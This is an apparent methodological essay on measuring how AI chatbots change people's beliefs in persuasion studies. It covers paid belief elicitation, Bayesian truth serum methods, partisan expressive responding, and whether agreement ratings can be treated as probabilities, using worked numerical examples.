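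The errors in these studies seem to depend at least as much on how the method is presented as on the binarized rule. Healy and Kagel recommend using the crossover list and explaining the method in the instructions but not on the screens where people answer. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honesty.

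### Whether to pay at all

In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) gave online participants probabilities and asked them to report them under the binarized rule, the crossover method, or no payment for accuracy. Both payment methods took more time and effort than no payment. Both also reduced accuracy, the binarized rule more than the crossover method.

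People who were better at reasoning with probabilities made smaller errors with the crossover method but not with the binarized rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, on the 190 Research Blog, reports that people who found the crossover method difficult often tried harder, which improved their accuracy. An earlier online study by two of the same researchers, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), found no difference in average accuracy on similar questions. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect that paying online participants in these ways improves their answers.

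The Pittsburgh study is weaker evidence for unpaid questions because its most accurate group could still win $8 and knew that accuracy would help. The result supports leaving out only the details of the payment.

Payment may also have benefits that don't show up when comparing errors. *Belief elicitation* (2015) compared five payment methods with unpaid questions in a two-player game. The unpaid answers were just as accurate, but the paid answers better predicted people's own actions. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will change someone's decisions might therefore prefer to pay. Healy and Kagel note that unpaid answers tend to be noisier and include more defaults such as 50%, which is a concern if people use 50% to mean they have no idea.

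The most important limitation is that people have little reason to lie about an urn, apart from any effect on their payment. Participants in a persuasion study may want to look open-minded, defend a political party or please the researcher. These motives could distort their unpaid answers even if unpaid answers about urns are accurate.

The usual payments may be too small to outweigh motives such as politeness. With a £10 prize and the binarized rule, exaggerating by 10 percentage points costs 10p on average, and exaggerating by 30 points costs 90p. A polite participant may accept losing 10p to avoid disappointing anyone.

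### Paying in a before-and-after study

A persuasion study usually asks for two reports about the same claim, which gives participants another way to hedge. Suppose Hana reports 0.9 before talking to a chatbot, and her credence then falls to 0.5. If the researcher pays for both reports under the quadratic rule, her first report pays well if the claim is true and badly if it is false. With her square-root attitude to money, she should report 0.44 the second time to narrow the gap between her total payments in the two cases. The study would then record a fall of 46 percentage points instead of 40.

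The standard solution is to pay for only one report, chosen at random at the end. Hana then never receives both payments, so she can't use one to insure the other. Healy's survey of earlier experiments lists one that found no hedging across tasks and one that found very little, so this precaution may rarely matter, but it adds no expense. The researcher still needs the claim to turn out true or false, since every method in this section bases payment on the outcome.

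Bias toward the centre would be a bigger problem because it shrinks the effect that the study is trying to measure. In a simple model that Danz and colleagues use, people report

(1 − α) × credence + α × 0.5

where α is the strength of the bias. If α is the same for everyone, any shift in credence shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. A control group doesn't correct this, because the difference between the groups shrinks as well.

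Danz and colleagues estimated α at 0.289 when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and 0.149 when it was 30% or 70%. Suppose a chatbot moves someone's credence from 0.5 to 0.8. If α is 0.289, their report moves from 0.5 to 0.71, so a 30-point shift looks like 21 points. The actual shift would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, but the reported shift would take a ratio of only 2.5. If the chatbot's evidence had a ratio of 2.5, the person moved too far, but their reports would match the reference update.

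Because α is larger further from the centre, some shifts shrink more than others. A rise in credence from 0.2 to 0.3 would appear as one from about 0.29 to 0.33, less than half its true size. Researchers can't easily correct for this afterwards. Danz and colleagues tried to recover the gender gap in confidence from the biased reports and failed.

If people learn how the payment works only after giving their first report, their second may change even though their credence hasn't. Researchers should therefore give the same explanation before both reports and withhold feedback about winnings until the end.

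If the researcher only needs to know whether a credence has passed a threshold, a single choice may be enough. For a threshold of 0.4, Hana could choose between £10 if the claim is true and a 40% chance of £10. If her credence is 0.7, choosing the lottery would cost her £3 on average, compared with 10p for a ten-point exaggeration under the binarized rule. Danz and colleagues suggest simpler questions of this kind because mistakes can cost participants more and the best answer can be easier to see. The incentive is still weak for someone whose credence is close to 0.4, and asking twice reveals a change in credence only if it crosses the threshold.

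Payment might also change how much the chatbot persuades people. Someone who expects to earn money for an accurate answer may check the chatbot's claims, ask where a statistic came from, or pay less attention to a moving story. She might also defer to the chatbot more if she thinks it knows the answer. In either case, the study would measure how people respond to persuasion when they have money at stake, though most chatbot users have none at stake.

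The closest evidence in Healy's survey comes from seven experiments on whether asking people for their beliefs changes how they later behave in games. Four found no change or mostly none. In games where players contribute to a shared fund, asking lowered contributions in one experiment and raised them in another. We can't tell from these results how payment would affect a conversation with a persuader.

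A researcher could test whether the prospect of payment changes how people respond to a persuasive chatbot by varying when they learn about the payment. Half of the participants would hear before the conversation that their final report might earn a prize, and the other half would hear only afterwards. Within each half, some would talk to a persuasive chatbot and some to a neutral one. Suppose the persuasive chatbot raised final reports by 12 points more than the neutral one did among people who learned about the payment afterwards, but by only 7 points more among those who knew in advance. Everyone would have had the same incentive when giving the final report, so the five-point difference would be an estimate of how much knowing about the payment in advance changed their response to the chatbot.

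## Measuring belief in claims that are never settled

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and most topics in persuasion experiments, such as whether a government should build more housing, never have one. Researchers who still want an honest measure of belief can ask about a related claim that has an outcome, compare people's answers with each other, or observe people's choices when they have something to lose. None of these methods measures quite the same thing as a credence in the original claim.

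### Checkable substitutes

Take the statement "Our city should make its buses free". Ruth supports it at 85 out of 100, mainly because she thinks pensioners on low incomes shouldn't have to worry about fares.

The quickest substitute is a published statistic. A researcher picks another city that made its buses free and asks Ruth how likely it is that car traffic there fell by at least 5% in the first year. The answer already exists, so the researcher can pay her the same day, but she might look it up. A forecast takes longer to settle but concerns her own city. The researcher asks how likely it is that car traffic will be at least 5% lower a year later if the council makes buses free in January, and cancels the bet if the council doesn't. If Ruth expects the council to raise parking charges at the same time, her forecast includes the effect of those charges as well as that of free buses.

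Suppose her credence in the forecast is 0.3 and her support is 85. One chatbot convinces her that free travel is a right, like free libraries. Her support rises to 95, but her credence stays at 0.3. If another chatbot shows her a good traffic study instead, her credence rises to 0.5 but her support stays at 85, because it never depended on traffic. A researcher would have to record both her credence and her support to detect the effects of both chatbots.

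The forecast makes a reference update possible, but it covers only the effect of free buses on car traffic. Asking for more forecasts, such as the cost to the council and the number of trips pensioners will make, would cover other effects, but no forecast measures how much Ruth thinks those trips matter.

An expert panel can give a verdict on a broader claim, such as "free buses would leave most residents better off within ten years". The researcher could promise that ten transport economists will vote on this in two years, and pay Ruth according to the majority's verdict. She then has to predict a vote. If c is her credence in the claim, a is the probability that the panel endorses it if it is true, and b is the probability that the panel endorses it if it is false, her credence in a favourable verdict is

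v = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Suppose c is 0.7, but Ruth thinks economists dislike giving things away, so a is 0.6 and b is 0.2. Then v is 0.48. A chatbot tells her, truthfully, that most of the panel have campaigned for free public transport. She raises a to 0.9 and b to 0.5, so v rises to 0.78. Her report has gone up by 30 percentage points, although her view of free buses hasn't changed.

The researcher could also ask Ruth for a and b and calculate c as (v − b)/(a − b). But this magnifies errors. If a and b differ by 0.4, an error of 5 points in v becomes 12.5 points in c.

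Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, studied belief in the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Many people who believe this would not accept any official verdict, so the researchers let people bet on two prominent predictions that the claim had inspired. They also tested sincerity in other ways, such as encouraging people to be honest. They concluded that nearly everyone who directly endorsed the claim genuinely believed it, although only about half of them were confident.

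Someone who says an election was stolen and bets real money that a court will agree is probably sincere. Refusing to bet is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a person can be sure that the election was stolen and equally sure that no court will ever rule that it was.

### Comparing answers with other people's

In 2004, Dražen Prelec published a way to reward honest answers without ever finding out the truth, which he called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each participant chooses an answer and predicts what share of the other participants will choose each answer. The researcher knows the actual shares as soon as the survey closes, so an ordinary proper scoring rule can reward the predictions. The participant's own answer earns a separate score:

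log(actual share who gave this answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

This can reward honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose the residents of a city say whether free buses would leave most residents better off. They all know that half of cities are keen, meaning that 60% of people think the answer is yes, and the other half are doubtful, meaning that 20% do. They don't know which kind they live in.

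A resident who thinks yes should give a probability of 0.75 to living in a keen city, because people like her are three times as common there. She predicts that 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% will say yes. A resident who thinks no gives a probability of only 1/3 to living in a keen city, and predicts 33%. If the city is in fact keen and everyone is honest, the average prediction for yes is about 42.5%. The score for yes is then log(0.60/0.425), or about 0.34. The other scores follow in the same way:

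| Answer | Score in a keen city | Score in a doubtful city | Average expected by someone who thinks yes | Average expected by someone who thinks no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of resident expect to do best by answering honestly, and nobody has to find out whether free buses work.

The score rewards an honest choice from a list of answers. If the choices are "yes" and "no", an answer is much less informative than a credence. A researcher could instead list probability ranges, such as 60% to 70%, but would then need enough participants in every range.

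The method also makes demanding assumptions. People have to start with the same idea of how opinions might be distributed, and those who share an opinion have to draw the same conclusions from it about everyone else. The group has to be large. Even then, honesty is guaranteed to be someone's best choice only if the others are honest too.

There is some evidence that the Bayesian truth serum works in practice. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, mostly tested it by asking people whether they recognised items such as brand names, some of which didn't exist. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. But recognising a brand is much simpler than having a view on free buses, and nobody was trying to change participants' minds.

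A persuader who talks to the whole group can violate the scoring method's assumptions. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot and still thinks the answer is no. He guesses that everyone had the same conversation, that 60% of people will now say yes, and that the others haven't considered this and still make the predictions in the example. He therefore expects a score of 0.34 for yes and −0.34 for no, so he expects to score higher by lying and answering yes.

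The payment also stops rewarding honesty if everyone understands how persuasive the chatbot is. Suppose all the participants predict that 90% will say yes, whatever they think themselves, and 90% do. Both answers then score log(1) = 0, so honesty earns no more than lying. Researchers can check for this by testing whether people who gave different answers made the same predictions.

Economists have developed related methods that make fewer demands on participants. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) introduced Bayesian markets, in which people trade instead of making predictions. Suppose an asset pays £1 multiplied by the share of people who say yes. In the example, it is worth 50p to someone who thinks yes and 33p to someone who thinks no. At a price of 40p, the first wants to buy and the second wants to sell, so their trades reveal what each of them thinks. But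 if a chatbot leads everyone to expect 90% to say yes, the asset is worth 90p to both, and their trades no longer show who thinks yes and who thinks no.

*Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) found that these markets can motivate people to obtain information at a cost before they answer. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) extended the approach to combine people's information about events that never resolve. This helps find a group's best answer, but persuasion researchers need to know what each person thinks.

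*Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) proposes *choice-matching*, which can also use predictions about other people. Tereick (2017) explains in a seminar abstract that a participant's score then depends partly on how well she predicted the others' answers and partly on how well people who gave the same answer as her predicted those answers. If she lies, she ties part of her pay to people whose predictions she thinks are worse.

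This works if people with the same honest answer have similar enough beliefs about other people, which may not be true after a persuasive conversation. Suppose half of those who now think yes are long-standing supporters who predict 50%, and half are new converts who predict 35%. People who think no still predict 33%. A convert expects people who think no to predict better, on average, than people who think yes, so she should answer no even though the chatbot convinced her.

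### What costly choices reveal

Researchers can also observe what people do at their own expense. But choices depend on how much people care as well as on what they believe, and donations are a clear example.

Suppose Grace can give part of a small bonus to a charity that runs reading lessons. Her credence that the lessons work is 0.4, and she would give 50p if she were certain. In a simple model, she gives 0.4 × 50p = 20p. A chatbot could get her to give 30p in several ways:

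| What the chatbot does | Credence that the lessons work | Gift if she were certain | Added to avoid looking mean | Actual gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 50p | 0p | 20p |
| Describes a successful trial of the lessons | 0.6 | 50p | 0p | 30p |
| Tells her about a boy who can't read his own post | 0.4 | 75p | 0p | 30p |
| Mentions how generous other people have been | 0.4 | 50p | 10p | 30p |

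Only the trial changed her credence, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would justify that change. The other two approaches raised her gift by the same amount without changing what she expects the lessons to do. The extra 21 pence or so that people gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI could come from any mixture of these effects.

The researcher could also ask Grace what she would give if an independent evaluator had already confirmed that the lessons work. Dividing her actual gift by this amount gives the right credence after the story about the boy (30/75 = 0.4), but not after the remark about other people's generosity, which adds 10p to both amounts (30/60 = 0.5). Her answer about the evaluator is also hypothetical, so she can overstate what she would give without having to pay it.

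The crossover method largely avoids this problem because its bet and its lottery pay the same prize. But it needs an outcome to settle the bet, and these topics don't have one.

Researchers can reasonably call a real donation *incentive-compatible*, since anyone who exaggerates their generosity has to pay for it. The donation is an honest measure of how much someone is willing to give. But the label doesn't mean that anyone scored a stated belief, or that a slider response with no money at stake in the same study is any more reliable. Readers should therefore check which answer the stakes applied to.

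### Paying partisans for correct answers

Political surveys provide some of the best evidence on whether payment matters more when people have a motive to misreport. They include factual questions with known answers that reflect well or badly on a party.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008. Each survey had five questions on facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit that made it hard to look up the answers. The researchers called an error *congenial* if it flattered the person's party. Because the Republican George W. Bush was president in both years, underestimating unemployment was a congenial error for Republicans and an uncongenial one for Democrats.

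Among people who received no incentive, congenial errors outnumbered uncongenial ones by 11.5 percentage points. Among those who could earn $1 or $2 for each correct answer, the difference was 6.1 points. The money couldn't have taught them anything about the economy, so about half of this partisan bias came from how people answered, not the information they had. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) also found that small payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. In some conditions, they paid people to admit when they didn't know, which reduces the temptation to guess in favour of one's party.

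Payment may not be necessary. In 2008, Prior and colleagues showed another group a message saying that it was really important to answer as accurately as possible. Partisan bias was 3.4 points in that group, 3.8 points in the paid group and 9.9 points in the group with neither. These estimates are imprecise, so payment could have worked noticeably better or worse than the message. But persuasion researchers could easily add a similar message at no cost.

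The reason the incentives work is less clear. Suppose a Republican in 2008 says that unemployment is falling. He may know that it is rising and say this to support his party, which political scientists call *partisan cheerleading*. Payment then gives him a reason to report what he already believed. Or he may have no figure in mind, and choose a low number because his party is in charge and so things are probably fine. If he is paid for accuracy, he thinks for longer and remembers that his neighbour has just lost her job. In this second case, he may not have had a settled credence until he read the question, and the payment affected which one he formed.

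In *Partisan Expressive Responding*, Graham (2026) reanalysed data from 44 American studies of these effects. The average partisan gap was about 19% of the answer scale when researchers did not encourage honesty or accuracy, and about 14% when they did. Payments for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about a third. Most of the gap remained, although some of the treatments may have been too weak to eliminate all the answers given to show party support rather than belief.

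Some people clearly misreport their beliefs. Graham describes a study that showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations. About 15% of Republicans said the obviously smaller Trump crowd was larger, compared with 4% of Democrats. But both explanations suggest that incentives should have larger effects on strong partisans and on educated people, and Graham found little sign of either. It is therefore still unclear how much of the overall effect is deliberate.

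Payment can also create a new distortion. Someone who distrusts official statistics may report the official figure because he expects the researcher to mark it as correct. His answer is then a prediction about the researcher, just as Ruth's was about the panel.

Researchers also disagree about whether paid or unpaid answers matter more. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), argue that the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political topics is limited and ambiguous. They think people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change. Someone who gives up such a claim for a dollar will still vote the same way, so the paid answer may predict his political behaviour less well. Graham replies that a person who doesn't believe something shouldn't count as a believer just because he acts like one. Graham is right for a study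 that needs credences, but a campaign that wants to predict votes may have good reason to prefer the unpaid answers.

Other findings suggest that many partisan answers are honest. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports a study finding that partisan differences in views of the economy after the 2024 election may be sincere. An earlier experiment by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, described in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, found that payment narrowed the divide only slightly. This is consistent with the larger effect that Prior and colleagues found, because the studies cover different topics, and many people probably have much firmer views on gun laws than on the exact unemployment rate.

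A constant amount of cheering is a fairly minor problem for a persuasion study, because it cancels out when researchers subtract one rating from another. It matters more if the chatbot changes how much people cheer. Prior and colleagues found that mentioning President Bush in the questions made answers somewhat more partisan and roughly halved the effect of the incentives, although neither result was conclusive. A chatbot that keeps mentioning a party might also make people's answers more partisan without changing their credences.

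### A paid quiz with a persuader

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) combined persuasion with payment for accuracy. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and future events, and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant during each question.

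For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The others did better or worse depending on what their partner was trying to do:

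| Persuader | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another participant | 78.0% | 62.4% |

A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone got 75.3% right, compared with 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

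This design requires separating the results by the direction of the argument. If we average the two columns, people with Claude got about 69% right and people with a human partner about 70%, almost the same as people working alone. Researchers who recorded only overall accuracy would have concluded that the persuaders had hardly any effect.

These results are better evidence of changed beliefs than responses on an unpaid slider would be. Someone who agreed with Claude to be polite, while thinking the other answer was more likely, would expect to lose money. Some people may have done this anyway, but politeness is a less plausible explanation for a 15-point fall in accuracy than for a similar change on an agreement scale.

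Paying people for correct answers doesn't show how far their credences moved, though. With two options, they should choose whichever answer they think is more likely. Someone whose credence in the right answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49 will switch, while someone who falls from 0.95 to 0.55 won't. The lower accuracy therefore shows that more credences ended up on the wrong side of 0.5, which could result from many small changes or a few large ones.

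Quiz takers also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and Liu and colleagues used these ratings to study trust. After people had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of answers that followed Claude's advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no significant fall after similar experiences with human persuaders. The researchers suggest that people learned to discount the model's arguments once they had found it unreliable. If so, the model's earlier messages affect how much weight people give its later ones, and a reference update for a long conversation has to account for this.

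But people earned money for correct answers, not for accurate confidence ratings, so they had no financial reason to report their confidence carefully. Low ratings are also hard to read as probabilities. If someone is only 30% sure of her answer to a two-option question, she should choose the other option, which she must think is 70% likely. A rating of 30 probably means something like "not very sure".

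This would be easy to fix because every quiz question eventually has a correct answer. Researchers could ask participants for the probability that the first option is correct, before and after the conversation, and pay for one randomly chosen report using the binarized scoring rule or the crossover method.

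## Whether an agreement rating can be converted into a probability

Persuasion researchers already have agreement ratings from tens of thousands of people, and collecting paid probability reports from as many would be slow and expensive. Converting the existing ratings into probabilities for use in a Bayesian model would be much more convenient. The simplest way is to divide by 100, so a rating of 70 becomes a credence of 0.7.

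### Four conditions

A conversion can work only if four things are true:

1. The rating and the probability concern the same proposition.
2. A higher rating always means a higher credence.
3. A given rating corresponds to the same credence before and after the conversation.
4. A given rating corresponds to the same credence for everyone, or the researcher estimates the relationship separately for each person.

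An agreement rating may not be convertible into a probability. In one part of their human experiments, Moore and colleagues let participants choose propositions from their own lives, such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role". A nurse might rate her agreement with this at 70 while being certain that a new job would be calmer and would pay less. Her rating reflects how she weighs calm against money, and there may be no proposition to which she gives a probability of 0.7.

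Someone can have a higher credence in a statement than another person but give it a lower rating, because the statement is weaker than what they believe. Suppose two men rate "Some police officers abuse their power". One is fairly sure that a few officers do, and answers 85. The other is certain that nearly all of them do, so he has a higher credence that at least some do, but he answers 40 because he finds the statement too weak.

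A conversation can also change how people use the scale. Suppose a woman types 100 for anything she believes, including that a new bridge will open late, though her credence in that is only 0.9. She then talks to a chatbot that keeps mentioning percentages and margins of error. She learns nothing about the bridge, but now types 90. Her second rating is a more accurate report of the same credence, but the researcher records a loss of confidence. An angry conversation could instead make people choose higher numbers to express an unchanged opinion more forcefully.

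Finally, people use the rating scale differently. Two people may both be 90% sure that the bridge will open late, but one types 90 and the other types 75 because he reserves ratings above 80 for claims he is absolutely certain of. Both then hear evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which should raise their credences to about 96%. The first types 96 and the second 78. If the researcher divides the ratings by 100 to get probabilities, the second person's odds seem to have risen by a factor of only 1.2, as if he had nearly ignored the evidence.

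### Dividing by 100

Even if all four conditions hold, dividing by 100 is one of many possible conversions, and the choice affects the results. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone in one group from 50 to 60 and everyone in another group from 85 to 95. Dividing by 100 would imply that the second group needed much stronger evidence to move the same ten points.

But perhaps people are reluctant to leave the middle of the scale, so that someone who types 60 is already 75% sure. The second conversion in this table allows for that:

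| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 50 to 60 | 85 to 95 |
| Credences if we divide by 100 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Credences under the second conversion | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 3 | 2.1 |

Both conversions keep the ratings in the same order, and the ratings alone aren't enough to determine which is right. But the choice of conversion changes which group appears to have moved more and which appears to have moved too far. Suppose the chatbot's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 2. Dividing by 100 then implies that the first group underreacted and the second overreacted. Under the second conversion, the first group overreacted and the second moved by about the right amount.

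When a rating is treated as a probability, giving a rating five points too high multiplies the odds by 1.2 if the correct rating is 50, but by 2.1 if it is 90. Conversion is therefore safer in the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues than in most others, because they admit only people whose initial ratings are between 25 and 75, although ratings can leave that range during the conversation.

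Researchers can keep the odds finite by converting a rating of 100 to 0.99 or 0.999 instead of 1. A move from 50 to 100 then implies a likelihood ratio of 99 or 999, depending on which value they choose.

Converting a group's average rating to a probability is even worse, because the average doesn't show how much each person's rating changed. A rise from 50 to 60 looks like a response to modest evidence, even if a fifth of the group became certain and nobody else's rating changed.

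### A simulated listener built on agreement ratings

Moore and colleagues put agreement ratings directly into a Bayesian model. They first collected 255 conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade a person. People answered the question "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" from 0 to 100 at the start, after each message and at the end. In the standard version, GPT-5 sent four short messages, arguing for the proposition if the person's starting rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise.

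The simulated listener is a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked propositions. Each proposition has a table that gives its probability depending on which of the propositions that influence it are true. The network for "Social media are making people stupid" includes the related beliefs that algorithmic feeds shorten people's attention spans and that digital literacy programmes reduce the harm.

One language model wrote the related beliefs and the links between them. The researchers then calculated the probability tables by having a second model predict the answers of a randomly selected American adult. The tables therefore reflect a language model's predictions about how opinions are related, which may differ from how they are related in people.

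The simulated listener handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five claims. It scores each claim for its direction, its relevance to each belief, and its use of logic, emotion and authority.
2. The network updates its probabilities.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

For each claim and each belief it targets, the second step uses these equations:

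f = (φ/3) × r

u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

likelihood ratio = 1 + f × u if u is positive, or 1/(1 + f × |u|) if u is negative

Here r is the claim's relevance to the belief, p is how far the claim supports the persuader's goal, and both range from 0 to 1. The claim's rhetorical force, φ, depends on how well its style suits the listener. Some of the simulated listeners respond only to logic, some only to emotion and some only to authority.

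Suppose GPT-5 argues that social media make people stupid, and claims that feeds shorten attention spans. If φ is 0.9, r is 1 and p is 0.9, then f is 0.3, u is 0.8 and the likelihood ratio is 1.24. The listener's credence in that claim rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If the main proposition has a probability of 0.66 when the claim is true and 0.34 when it is false, its probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. This increase is small, but four messages can contain 20 such claims.

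The arithmetic is Bayesian, but this likelihood ratio represents how persuasive the listener should find the claim, not how strong the evidence is. For a listener who responds to emotion, a sad story about a bullied child can raise the probability that social media makes people stupid, even if people would tell such stories whether or not it does.

This is reasonable for a model that aims to predict how people respond, but it prevents the simulator from supplying a reference update. A researcher who compared a real person with the simulator could learn whether the person moved further than people usually do, but not whether the person moved further than the evidence justified.

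The model also treats agreement as a probability. When the researchers had a language model write the related beliefs, they required each to be something that "can reasonably be assigned a probability". The main propositions came from existing debate topics and didn't have to meet this requirement. Human participants read in the instructions that they would report how much they *supported* the proposition, then rated how much they *agreed* with it. The network stores this rating as the probability that the proposition is *true*.

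Moore and colleagues compared the network with two simpler listeners. One was an ordinary language model playing the part of the participant, and the other was a language model that also received a description of the network. The main results were:

| Listener | Human-likeness score (0 to 100) | Replay error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.1429 |
| Language model with a description of the network | 64.2 | 0.1450 |
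| Ordinary language model | 64.7 | 0.1454 |
| People | 80.0 | 0.1507 |

GPT-5.4 assigned the human-likeness scores by reading 50 conversations of each kind, along with the listener's ratings after each message, and judging how human the listener seemed. The network's score is good evidence that its replies and changes of rating look natural to a language model, but it isn't evidence that the ratings are probabilities, because a series such as 42, 50, 48, 53 looks equally natural whether it records credence or enthusiasm.

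The replay error is closer to a measure of accuracy. For this test, 84 people talked about the social media proposition and also rated the related beliefs before and after the conversation. The researchers started each simulator with beliefs similar to a real participant's and checked how closely it matched people who had started in a similar position. The error combines mistakes about the main proposition, the related beliefs and the changes in those beliefs. The human figure measures how well one person's results predicted another's.

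The simulators' errors are all around 14 points on a 100-point scale and differ by no more than a quarter of a point. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal. Because about half of the people in this test barely changed their ratings, a simulator whose ratings never changed might also have done quite well, but the comparison doesn't include one. The test compares predicted ratings with actual ratings, so a simulator could get a perfect score even if none of the ratings were credences.

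A third test gives a better reason to prefer the network. The researchers replaced GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or false. The network moved less than it did with GPT-5, while both language-model listeners moved more. In one case, repetition alone moved the ordinary language model from 0.03 to 0.92. A listener that responds this way is a poor guide to which persuaders work on people. This result supports the network's way of handling arguments, but it provides little evidence about the scale the network uses.

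The human ratings are a reason to be cautious about converting agreement into probability. In the 84 conversations about social media, one cluster of 44 people moved an average of about 4 points in GPT-5's direction, and the other 40 people moved an average of about 44. If ratings are credences, someone whose rating fell from 90 to 46 responded as though she had heard evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 against the proposition. GPT-5 sent only four messages of up to 300 characters each. It had permission to lie, so it could have invented evidence that strong. But it seems at least as likely that she used 90 to express a strong opinion that she held loosely, which a single probability can't represent.

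### Ratings as best estimates

Some political scientists use a different Bayesian model, in which a person can hold a strong opinion without being sure of it. The model treats the person as estimating a continuous quantity, such as how honest a politician is on a scale from 0 to 100. The probabilities they assign to the possible values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Their rating is the *mean* of the distribution, which is their best estimate. Their certainty is its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance.

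New information also has a value and a precision. Bayes' rule then gives a weighted average:

new mean = (prior mean × prior precision + signal × signal precision) / (prior precision + signal precision)

Suppose a voter's best estimate is 40, with a precision of 3, and she reads a report that suggests 80, with a precision of 1. Her new estimate is (3 × 40 + 1 × 80)/4 = 50. Her new precision is 4, so she is surer than before. If her prior precision had been 1, the same report would have moved her to 60.

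A rating of 50 no longer means that someone is undecided, because a voter can be very sure that a politician is moderately honest. PUPPET's confidence slider makes sense in this model because it could record precision.

The two models also predict different changes in ratings. Suppose another voter starts at 90 with a precision of 3 and reads the same report. Her estimate falls to 87.5 because the report suggests a value below 90. If ratings were credences in a single proposition, and both voters agreed about what the report meant, the report would have to move both ratings in the same direction.

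Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, use the normal model to describe how voters learn, but they warn that the opinions researchers track often mix beliefs and preferences. To say which party would manage the economy best, a voter has to predict what each party would achieve and decide whether she cares more about unemployment or interest rates. The model therefore suits a rating of a politician's honesty much better than a rating of a policy. If a voter rates "The government should build more housing" at 70, it is hard to say what quantity she is estimating, unless there is a correct level of agreement.

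The choice between these models can reverse a study's conclusion. Gerber and Green compared yearly changes in presidential approval among Democrats and Republicans from the 1950s to 1988. The two parties' changes correlated at 0.77 when measured in percentage points and 0.79 in log-odds. Gerber and Green concluded that there was little sign of partisan bias in how people learn, since both parties' supporters reacted to events in much the same way.

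Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, uses the same normal model to argue the opposite. Suppose Republicans rate a president at 70 and Democrats at 30, both with a precision of 3, and everyone hears bad news that suggests 20, with a precision of 1. Republicans fall to 57.5 and Democrats to 27.5, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. With equal precisions, any news that both groups interpret in the same way brings them closer together, because the people furthest from it move most. If the groups move in parallel, something must be keeping them apart, which Bartels thinks is partisan bias.

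Bartels applied this reasoning to ratings of how the first President Bush was handling the economy, on a scale from −1 to +1. The gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats grew from 0.73 in 1990 to 0.83 in 1992. Bartels estimates that without partisan bias it would have shrunk to 0.40.

This argument depends on treating the ratings as means. If they were credences, news with the same likelihood ratio for everyone would change everyone's log-odds by the same amount, and the gap in log-odds would never shrink. We would therefore expect unbiased people's log-odds to move in parallel. Gerber and Green's figures can't settle the matter because their log-odds describe the share of people who approve of a president, not anyone's credence.

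Parallel movement is possible without bias even in the normal model. Suppose Democrats start at 30 with a precision of 1 and Republicans at 70 with a precision of 9. The same bad news can lower both groups by five points, to 25 and 65, because Republicans were surer to begin with. Bullock's *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009) concludes more generally that learning need not make Bayesians agree, and that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias. To find bias, a researcher has to know how sure people were and how they interpreted the news, as well as how their ratings changed.

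Bartels also looked at factual questions, where differences in values can't explain disagreement. In 1988, more than half of strong Democrats said inflation had got worse since 1980, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Only 13% of strong Republicans said so. But unpaid answers to factual questions aren't necessarily credences either. In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, Bullock says the partisan gap collapses when researchers encourage people even slightly to say they don't know.

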